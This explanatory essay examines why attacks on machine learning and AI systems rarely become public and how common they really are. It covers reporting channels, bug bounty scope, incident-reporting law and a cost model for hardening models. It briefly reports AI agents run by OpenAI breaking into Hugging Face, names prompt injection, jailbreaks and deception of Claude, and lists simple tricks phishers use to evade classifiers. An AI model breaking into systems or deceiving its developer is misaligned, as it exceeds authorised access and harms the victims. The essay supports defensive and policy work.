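The breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, has a much fuller public record than the VirusTotal case. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the site. OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations. Readers can compare the three accounts, whereas for VirusTotal they have only a summary of what one security firm noticed. Agreement among the accounts would be stronger evidence where the outside investigators could examine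 the original logs themselves than where they relied on material that OpenAI had selected.

MITRE's July release does not include the breach, which is unsurprising so soon after the event. It will be awkward to classify, because in most ATLAS cases a person attacks an AI system, whereas here AI agents attacked a company. It would fit more easily into the scheme that Kumar and colleagues use, which records whether an AI system acted or was the target and has a separate category for failures without an attacker.

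## What keeps attacks out of the public record?

The public learns of an attack on a machine learning system only if someone notices that something went wrong, recognises it as an attack, and reports it to somebody who can act. The recipient must then accept it as a security matter, and somebody must publish it. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, all five steps happened within weeks, but many other attacks probably stay out of the public record because one of them is missed.

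If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of attacks that pass each step in turn, the share that becomes public is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. If half passed each step, only 1 in 32 (about 3%) would become public. Nobody knows the real values, and they surely differ between kinds of attack. Suppose evasions and API key thefts were equally common, but companies noticed 10% of the evasions and 90% of the thefts. If both were then equally likely to pass the later steps, the public record would contain nine thefts for every evasion.

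### Noticing that something happened

A conventional break-in often leaves traces, such as a login from a strange address or an altered file, but an attack that misleads a model may leave only a wrong answer, and models give many of those without any attacker. Suppose a spam filter lets through about 1,000 spam messages a day. If the errors are independent, chance alone will typically move that number by about 32 (the square root of 1,000). A spammer whose trick gets another 50 messages through would hardly stand out even in an exact count, and the company doesn't have an exact count because many people delete spam without reporting it.

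Victims often notice nothing odd either. When an assistant recommends a supplier because of a planted memory, the user sees only a plausible recommendation. An attack like ShadowLeak may leave no record on the victim's network.

Evidence of an attack may be gone by the time anyone investigates. The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of the most advanced AI models, and Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its security section. Signatories recognise that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before they become aware of it. To reconstruct a prompt injection, for example, an investigator would need the user's request, the documents the software fetched, and the version of the model that processed them. Companies have a good reason not to keep all this, since stored conversations put users' privacy at risk.

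### Telling an attack from a mistake

A user who marks a spam message as legitimate may have clicked the wrong button. Google could recognise the campaigns against Gmail's filter as hostile because the spammers filed huge numbers of false reports, but a patient group that filed a few reports from each of many accounts would look more like ordinary users.

Attacks on language models can also be hard to reproduce, because the software usually picks each word partly at random and the same request can produce different answers. If a planted instruction works one time in five, an engineer who repeats the request three times has a 51% chance (0.8³) of never seeing it work, and might reasonably conclude that the original answer was a fluke. Ten attempts would reduce that chance to 11%.

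### Finding someone to tell

Outsiders who discover a flaw need somewhere to report it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, so the sample ranges from developers such as Google and OpenAI to firms that build apps on other companies' models. They checked the companies' websites and the main platforms for bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), and also used ordinary search engines.

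The study found no public reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran bug bounties, and 16% accepted reports without paying for them. The remaining 21 companies gave little more than a contact address. A company without a public channel may still test its products privately, but an outsider who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell.

Researchers may also worry about being sued. Among policies that mentioned AI, 67% included some form of safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for researchers who follow the rules. Only 18% of the other policies did.

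In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems, including those run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the US agency CISA, as well as catalogues such as ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know some of these systems existed.

The systems differed widely in which reports they accepted and what information they requested. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while MITRE's had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Most had a field for the model's name but no separate ones for its version or how the reporter had accessed it, although developers said they needed these details to fix a flaw. Eight of the systems coordinated with other organisations in some way, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with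 competitors. Someone who finds a prompt that works against several companies' models may therefore have to report it to each company separately.

FLARE-AI is a proposed online form that can send the same report to several developers, agencies and databases. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows reporters only the questions that fit their case. It writes each report in a standard machine-readable format and suggests recipients based on the models named. The reporter chooses who receives the report, or can download it without sending it. The system doesn't store a central copy.

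Several of the organisations have committed to receiving these reports. Security researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, which helped to improve its wording. Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs, and leave that to future work. They also acknowledge that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and that smaller developers might struggle to connect their systems to it.

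The answers to FLARE-AI's opening questions also wouldn't be enough to count attacks. The person reporting a flaw says whether it has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. They could truthfully answer yes to both about an accident that an attacker might later imitate.

### What companies accept as a security flaw

Of the 264 companies that Piao and colleagues studied, 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that develop models, the share was 48%. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of flaw.

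| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are easy to misread because the 90% for model extraction comes from only ten mentions, and most of the 264 companies had no stated position. A company may also accept more than its policy covers. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

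Companies most readily accepted flaws with a familiar result, such as one customer reading another's data, and cared less about how the attacker did it. They were much more reluctant when the result was only a bad answer. Amazon's policy described some of these problems as having "no clear application security impact". Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Meta excluded problems that testers can't consistently reproduce, which rules out some genuine attacks on models with random outputs.

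These reasons make sense for a bounty programme, which exists to pay for flaws that engineers can fix. If a company paid for every false statement its chatbot made, it would soon receive more reports than it could read. Anthropic expanded its bounty programme to look for weaknesses in its safeguards, while OpenAI directed reports of false statements to a separate channel without rewards. But a report sent to a feedback form may never reach anyone who would treat it as a possible attack.

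Policies also changed slowly. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that they could copy models on Amazon's service, but no company in the sample explicitly accepted reports of model extraction until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did. Piao and colleagues also recall that Boucher and colleagues got little response when they reported that hidden characters could fool commercial language software, and that most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

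To compare the policies with real events, Piao and colleagues took 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database, up to December 2024, and linked 320 of them (319 in one passage of the paper) to 47 companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft focused heavily on model theft and adversarial examples, which made up less than 10% of the incidents.

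The database may contain few security incidents partly because of the same obstacles that keep attacks out of the public record in general, so the low count does not show that these three companies worry about the wrong things. The database relies heavily on news reports, and a chatbot's insult is easy to report because anyone can see it, while nobody outside a company sees a competitor copying its model. Piao and colleagues note that companies may fix technical flaws quietly and that some attackers remain undetected.

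### What the law requires companies to report

A bounty policy covers what outsiders report to a company. The law determines whether the company must tell anyone else, and the new AI laws set high thresholds for requiring disclosure.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds:

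- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The GTG-1002 hackers' use of Claude, as Anthropic described it, would not have qualified, because people supervised the work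 and nobody reported damage on that scale.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its final text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier, broader version included theft or unauthorised use of a model's weights or the model itself, even if nobody was hurt, provided the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The 2026 amendment also reduced the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

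The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice, one optional way to comply with the Act, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a five-day deadline for reporting these breaches and lists the theft of model weights as an example. The European Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

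Article 73 of the same Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Latham & Watkins expected the guidance on this duty to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

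US securities law protects investors rather than users. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring companies with publicly traded shares to disclose a cybersecurity incident if it is "material", which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule can cover an attack on any kind of computer system, but it does not apply to companies whose shares are not publicly traded.

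| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |
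| EU rules for systemic-risk models | 2 to 15 days under the code | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities | No automatic publication |
| EU Article 73 | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authorities | No automatic publication |
| SEC rule | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material | The SEC, in a public filing | The filing itself |

Both American states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so journalists can't use those laws to obtain them. In California, officials may pass reports to legislators and the governor, but even these copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

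### Three test cases

Suppose first that spammers retrain a large email service's filter with false reports, and millions of fraudulent messages reach inboxes. The company could legally keep the attack secret. None of the AI laws would require a report, because a spam filter is normally not a frontier model and the EU does not class it as a high-risk use. The securities rule could apply in theory, but investors in a company of Google's size would hardly care about a week of spam filter failures.

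In the second case, a criminal uses a flaw like EchoLeak to steal documents through an office assistant. This falls far below the reporting thresholds in California and New York. In Europe, the model's developer might have to report it as a serious cybersecurity breach, though the company could argue that the fault was in the surrounding product, not the model. Older laws matter more. If the documents contain personal data, EU data protection law usually gives the company responsible for that data 72 hours to tell a regulator, and requires it to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Many US states have similar laws. If the thief takes only business plans, these laws don't apply, and the public will hear of the theft only if a listed company decides that its loss is material.

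A flaw that researchers find first, as happened with EchoLeak itself, triggers none of these duties, because nobody has suffered an incident.

If a thief copied the weights of a leading model and kept them, California and New York would require a report only if someone died or was injured as a result. They would not require one even if the thief gained and the developer lost billions of dollars, because the $1 billion threshold applies only when the model itself does one of the three listed things. A developer following the EU code would have to tell the AI Office within five days. It would then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). None of this would automatically become public. If the developer's shares were publicly traded,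 it would probably have to disclose the theft to investors, because the model might be among its most valuable assets. The US Attorney General can delay such a disclosure if it would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

### The case for silence, and the reply

Companies have good reasons to say little about attacks, because a detailed description of how they caught one shows the attacker what to do differently. For example, if Google announced that it ignored any account that marked more than 30 spam messages a day as legitimate, spammers would keep each account to 30.

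Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually wait to publish it until the maker has fixed it, when the information is much less useful to attackers. This works less well for language models. If nobody can fully prevent jailbreaks, a published one may keep working, perhaps on several companies' models. Publishing an attack may also expose customers' information or warn suspects during an investigation. And a company that reports its attacks may look less safe than a competitor that had more and reported none.

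Most of these arguments justify withholding the details of an attack, but not the fact that it happened. Bursztein described the attempts to retrain Gmail's filter without giving the exact limits that Google used to stop them. His account seems unlikely to have helped the spammers, who already knew what they had tried. The fear of looking worse than a competitor is an argument for a legal duty to report attacks, because every company would then have to do so.

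Longpre and colleagues argue that secrecy also harms other companies. A flaw in one model may exist in others, and their developers can't fix it if they don't know about it. Confidential reporting addresses much of the companies' concern, since details go to people who can use them without becoming public. To make reporting less threatening, the EU code also states that it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

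But outsiders can't use confidential reports to check a company's claims. The evidence that Anthropic shared privately about GTG-1002 and the copying of Claude may have helped other companies defend themselves, but independent researchers still had to rely on Anthropic's account for much of what happened.

Anonymised summaries may help only a little. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, and California's list may be just as short. With so few companies, readers could often guess which one had reported a serious theft, so officials may feel obliged to keep the summary very vague.

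## How common are such attacks, and what methods do attackers use?

Companies keep most of their evidence private, so outsiders disagree about how common attacks on machine learning systems are. In 2020 Microsoft reported a notable increase in such attacks over four years but published no counts. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argued in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) that most companies are so unlikely to face these attacks that strengthening the model itself isn't worthwhile.

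Engineers call this "strengthening robustness" or "hardening". They typically train the model on deliberately altered inputs as well as ordinary ones, until small alterations rarely change its answers. This can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as normal training. A hardened model is usually also less accurate on ordinary inputs, because it no longer uses patterns that improve its predictions but that an attacker could exploit.

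Microsoft and its critics could both be right. If attacks on a company rose from two a year to six, they would have tripled but would still be rare.

### Eight supposedly real cases

In the version of their paper published in 2025, Raff and colleagues examined cases that others had presented as real-world attacks. They took most from MITRE's ATLAS, leaving out any without another detailed source, and added some well-known research that claimed to be practical. They ended up with eight cases and six possible objections to treating a case as a serious risk.

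| Objection | Cases it applies to |
|---|---|
| The attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal | A sticker on a hat that defeats face recognition |
| The attack would not give a realistic attacker what he wants | Copied translation models, hat sticker, Proofpoint's spam filter, voice identification |
| Ordinary measures outside machine learning would largely prevent it | Chinese tax fraud, voice identification |
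| It happened in a purely academic setting, without a full system | Copied translation models, hat sticker, voice identification |
| Academics attacked a realistic or live system, but without malice | Copied translation models |
| Outsiders reported it to the victim, and criminal use is plausible but unconfirmed | Cylance's antivirus product, Clearview AI's exposed data, Proofpoint's spam filter |

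The eighth case, Bing's use of Google's search results, drew no objection. Only the tax fraud is clearly a crime.

The Berkeley team in the translation case meant no harm, so the objection about malice is fair. The objection that the work was purely academic is weaker, because the researchers queried live services and later fooled two of them.

Raff and colleagues also argue that a thief would gain little, since the attack covered only one pair of languages. Google Translate supports more than 100 languages, and 102 languages would form 5,151 pairs (102 × 101/2). A thief who had to collect sentences for every pair might as well build his own translator. But this assumes that he wants every pair, and a firm that translates only Japanese contracts into English needs just one.

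The paper calls model theft in general "problematically unrealistic", partly because a copy always lags behind the original. But if Anthropic's accusations against Chinese labs are right, some competitors find copying worthwhile, perhaps because they can combine what they copy with their own work. A model slightly behind the best can still be very valuable.

In the Bing case, Raff and colleagues treat Microsoft as the alleged attacker. They describe Google's planted results as defensive poisoning, which let Google find out whether someone was taking its data. The case involved two real companies, a live service and an obvious commercial motive, but Raff and colleagues point out that neither side needed machine learning to do what it did.

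### What happens when Tay is left out

Raff and colleagues excluded attacks made through "human-only efforts", and gave Tay as their example. This makes sense for deciding whether to harden a model, because training Tay to resist tiny changes in its input would not have stopped users from typing "repeat after me".

The rule makes much less sense for estimating how often attackers mislead machine learning systems. Human effort is often the cheapest method, so the rule excludes some of the most likely attacks. It might also exclude the 4chan campaign against CNN's app and the lies that the GTG-1002 hackers told Claude. The finding that attacks using specialised algorithms are rare doesn't show that attacks in general are rare.

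Including Tay would raise the number of clearly hostile cases from one to two. It would not weaken the argument about hardening, because the paper suggests the simpler remedy of having someone review new data and model updates before release. That advice applies only if Tay learned from its users, which remains uncertain.

The exclusion is also hard to apply consistently. The paper keeps one case in which Google's engineers clicked on their planted search results by hand, and another in which a badly configured web service exposed Clearview's data. Its introduction even calls Google Photos' labelling of two Black people as "gorillas" an attack by people trying to confuse the system or find flaws in it, although Jacky Alciné was only looking through his own pictures.

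Requiring a second detailed source excludes weakly documented cases such as the VirusTotal files. This makes the remaining cases more reliable, but it also favours published research over attacks that companies kept quiet.

Beyond the eight cases, Raff and colleagues rate how realistic each kind of attack is for an average company. They consider evasion realistic when the attacker has little or partial knowledge of the model, but they consider poisoning unrealistic. An attacker who knows everything about the model can probably do something easier. For example, a person who could secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the medical record. Partial knowledge helps much less than full knowledge. In one study they cite, attacks under realistic conditions succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% with full knowledge of the model.

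The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement, not on measurements, and they warn that a particular company may face different risks, as Google does with Gmail's spam filter.

### How attackers get past filters

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), who include researchers at Meta and Norton, found in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers mostly use simpler methods than gradients. An attacker can use a gradient to find which small changes to an input will most affect a model's answer. The birdsong attack on Kaldi relied on gradients, as does much of the academic literature.

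Their first case study describes how Facebook stops spam. Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture with a link. Facebook first checks whether a program is doing the posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves like a spammer's, for example by acting unusually fast. A classifier then examines the picture and text. Academic attacks usually target only this classifier.

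A blocked spammer can't easily tell which check caught him. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, ask him to prove that he is human, or wait to see what he does next. Some laboratory methods require sending the service tens of thousands of slightly different pictures, which would probably trigger the first check, so there is good reason to expect spammers to use other methods. Apruzzese and colleagues give no figures for how much spam gets past all four checks.

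For their second case study, the researchers examined the records of a security company whose image classifiers look for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs. Among those imitating the 40 most popular targets, it was unsure about 9,174 and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 that might have been designed to fool the classifiers.

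The criminals used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23, cropped parts of the page on 20, and left out the name on 16. On others, they stretched the logo, changed the background or misspelled words such as "password". The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, so some pages used more than one. Many of these methods make it harder for software to read text in an image, and phishers have used similar ones for decades.

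The 100 pages don't measure how common evasion is, because the researchers had decided to stop at that number. They make up about 2% of the 4,600 pages reviewed, but the share across all phishing could differ, since a page that fooled the classifiers completely would have been confidently labeled safe and never reached an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues also can't be certain how anyone made these pages. A criminal could have used a gradient to decide how to blur a logo, though trying a few versions would be easier. MITRE's record of phishing sites with altered logos probably describes the same work.

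The third case study is a contest held in August and September 2021. Each team had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same to a person but got past seven detectors. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

| Place | Queries | What the organisers' records and the teams' accounts show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two Kaspersky scientists, finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Led the contest before the winners overtook them |
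| 3 | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

Researchers often judge an attack by how many queries it uses. The winners' attack used the fewest, but it may have taken the most work. Two people working over 42 days could have spent up to 84 person-days, seven times the third team's 12 (eight times, according to the paper). The real difference was probably smaller, because the winners spent part of the contest waiting to see how others did. A criminal who pays for labour might still prefer the method that used 9,982 queries.

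### Research and practice

Published research is a poor guide to which attacks are common. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these papers, 63% used images as test data, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems. Researchers have good reason to study images, which are easy to obtain and compare, but criminals make money more directly from phishing and malware.

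The team also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. This is weak evidence that attacks are rare, since a journalist writing about a spammer who fooled a filter might use neither term. The paper also repeats the misquoted version of Gartner's forecast.

Some Microsoft researchers took a similar view of attackers' methods in 2020, the year the company reported rising attacks. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and tried to break them. They concluded that unsophisticated attacks were "currently more probable and just as hard to defend against".

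Many of the weaknesses the researchers found were in the code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, one model might fail to reject an invalid input and pass it on to another that had not been trained to handle such inputs. Making each model more accurate would not fix this. The researchers rarely succeeded on their first attempt, even though they knew the models' parameters and all the surrounding software. On video, an altered object might fool a model in one frame but not the next.

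This was a red-team exercise, so it can't show how often outsiders attacked Microsoft. But it suggests that the company's report of rising attacks and the sceptics' argument may be about different kinds of attack. Microsoft's "attacks on commercial ML systems" could include many simple ones that Raff and colleagues would not count.

Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, said in a 2022 discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that his team gave gradient-based attacks low priority because many attacks that were more common already got past detection. In his view, building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern was harder for a criminal than calculating the altered input.

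### What practitioners report

Surveys can reach companies that have never published anything about an attack. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who worked with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but most of the events they described were either not circumventions or impossible to identify.

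| What the 24 people described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other ordinary security problem, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| No clear description | 9 |

Only five of the 139 people (3.6%) described an attack of the kind researchers study, and even this figure may be too high. Two of the three evasion reports were about self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third described job seekers who spammed a system to improve their search results. One of the two poisoning reports was vague, and the other described employees of a partner company who labelled training data, feared that automation would replace them, and delayed or sabotaged the work.

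The true number could also be higher. Answering a later question, another participant described users who tested which comments set off the company's spam and abuse filters and shared what they learned. That sounds like evasion, but it was not among the five. Someone else recalled that one overrepresented family of malware had made a model worse. From outside, this might have looked like the flood of ransomware on VirusTotal, but the participant blamed a badly configured filter.

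Even with a random sample of 139 people, a result of 3.6% would be compatible with a true share of about 1.5% to 8%. This sample was not random, because Grosse and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a software toolkit for testing models against attacks. Nine people declined because they felt they knew too little or that the subject wasn't relevant to them, and one declined because of confidentiality. Only about a third of the participants worked for organisations with more than 500 employees, so the results are weak evidence about Google or Meta.

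The question also didn't specify a time period, and some people reported several circumventions, so the 3.6% is the share of participants who described such an event, not the number of attacks per company or per year.

Asking people what they fear is even less reliable. One study asked participants about a made-up threat, a pattern in training data that deletes the model after training. Participants rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

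Two years later, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, assembled a database of 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and new ones. Many resulted from a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy, which supports the view that attackers often succeed without special techniques. But the database can't show the rate of attacks because it leaves out organisations that had none. People who suffered an attack may be especially willing to describe it, which would raise the count, or their employers may forbid them to, which would lower it.

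Published incident reports also often omit details about the company and its AI system, which makes it hard to work out what the attackers wanted. In late 2024, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues) still mentioned only "several" reported real-world incidents and called for practical standards for reporting them.

### Whether language models change the picture

Most of this evidence concerns classifiers or predates AI assistants that can read email and use tools. Language models are easier to attack because an ordinary sentence can be enough, whereas a spammer must at least alter a picture to fool an image classifier, and may need several attempts.

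Attackers also have more access to systems like ChatGPT and Gemini. Anyone can query them, and they read pages written by strangers. By contrast, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggested that practitioners might worry little about attacks because outsiders seldom had access to their models. An assistant with access to a company's files is also a more valuable target than a program that labels photographs.

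If attackers prefer methods that take few resources and bring good rewards, attacks on assistants should become common. Several recent cases fit this expectation, such as the 31 companies' planted recommendations and GTG-1002's deception of Claude. Google also searched the open web and found that malicious instructions were increasing, though it reported none that worked.

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, incident-reporting experts Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) write that attackers increasingly target AI agents, but that there are "relatively few documented operational incidents" of attacks on AI. They say attackers still overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with software suppliers to attacks optimised against a particular model.

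They cite Apruzzese and colleagues and the 2024 incident database for that preference. The newer paper therefore repeats older evidence and doesn't show that attackers have behaved the same way since agents became widespread. Its evidence that attacks on agents are increasing is also limited. It consists of a rise in the OECD's count of AI incidents, which isn't limited to security, and a list of flaws in products such as Microsoft's Copilot, which is not evidence that attackers have exploited them.

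The distinction between simple and sophisticated attacks matters less for AI assistants. In the Storm-2139 and Amazon Q cases, attackers combined an ordinary security breach with an attempt to misuse or mislead an AI system. A survey limited to "adversarial machine learning" might miss both cases, while a survey of all security problems might not record that an AI system was the target.

AI could also reduce the cost of the more sophisticated methods. Berlin thought engineering was the expensive part of evading a detector, and the phishing contest showed how much time it could take. Programming agents can now do some of that work. If criminals can have an agent build and test an evasion tool, such attacks may not stay as rare as they were in 2022. This is a prediction based on cost, not an observed trend.

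### Why the missing number matters

A company that doesn't know how often it is attacked can't tell whether hardening a model is worthwhile. Raff and colleagues show this by comparing the expected cost of errors with and without hardening. Their model uses five quantities:

- A is the normal model's accuracy.
- z is the accuracy lost through hardening.
- p is the share of inputs that are attacks.
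- c_n is the cost of an ordinary error.
- c_a is the cost of an error caused by an attack.

They assume that every attack fools the normal model. Attacks have no special effect on the hardened model, which gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. The two models then cost the same when

c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z).

The left side is the cost of the normal model's errors, and the right side is the cost of the hardened model's. Subtracting the common terms leaves

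p c_a(A − z) = (1 − p)c_n z.

Hardening pays while the left side, the savings on attacks, is larger than the right side, the cost of extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. The greatest loss of accuracy that the company should accept is therefore

z = p c_a A / (p c_a + (1 − p)c_n).

The paper's simplified equation omits a factor of z after one c_n. The next result, z = pA when the two costs are equal, is correct and agrees with this formula.

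Suppose a model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, 1% of its inputs are attacks that always succeed, and all errors are equally harmful. Out of 10,000 inputs, the model gets all 100 attacks wrong and 495 (5%) of the other 9,900, for a total of 595 errors. A hardened model with 94.05% accuracy would also make 595 errors, so hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

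The answer changes greatly if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. A bank may recover money from a customer whose loan it approved by mistake, but not from a fraudster who has moved the money abroad. The table gives the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for a model that starts at 95%.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
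|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

Suppose hardening a model would lower its accuracy by three percentage points, and a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error. A company should harden the model if one input in 1,000 is an attack, but not if only one in 10,000 is. Public evidence about Google or Amazon isn't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

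In this calculation, p should include only attacks that hardening the model would stop. It should exclude, for example, attacks that use a stolen password, and perhaps phishing pages with no logo. For this purpose, Raff and colleagues had good reason to exclude Tay. A company may face thousands of attacks a day and still gain little from hardening its model if hardening would stop few of them.

The model also leaves out the cost of hardening at first. When the paper adds it, hardening becomes even less attractive, but the size of the company matters. Suppose hardening costs an extra $1 million, every error costs $1, 1% of inputs are attacks, and the hardened model is half a percentage point less accurate. Hardening then saves $0.0095 − $0.005 = $0.0045 per input, so it pays for itself after about 222 million inputs. A small firm might never process that many, but in 2025 Google blocked that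 many ads about every ten days. The advice that most companies don't need hardened models may therefore not apply to the largest ones.

The calculation treats p as fixed, but attackers respond to defences. Raff and colleagues recognise this and expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies fix their ordinary security weaknesses. They recommend that governments, banks and companies that supply models to others consider hardening sooner.

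They also recommend that companies check a random sample of their models' answers to put an upper limit on p. If reviewers found no attacks among 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than one input in 1,000 was an attack. To establish a limit of one in 10,000, they would need to check about 30,000 inputs and recognise every attack among them.
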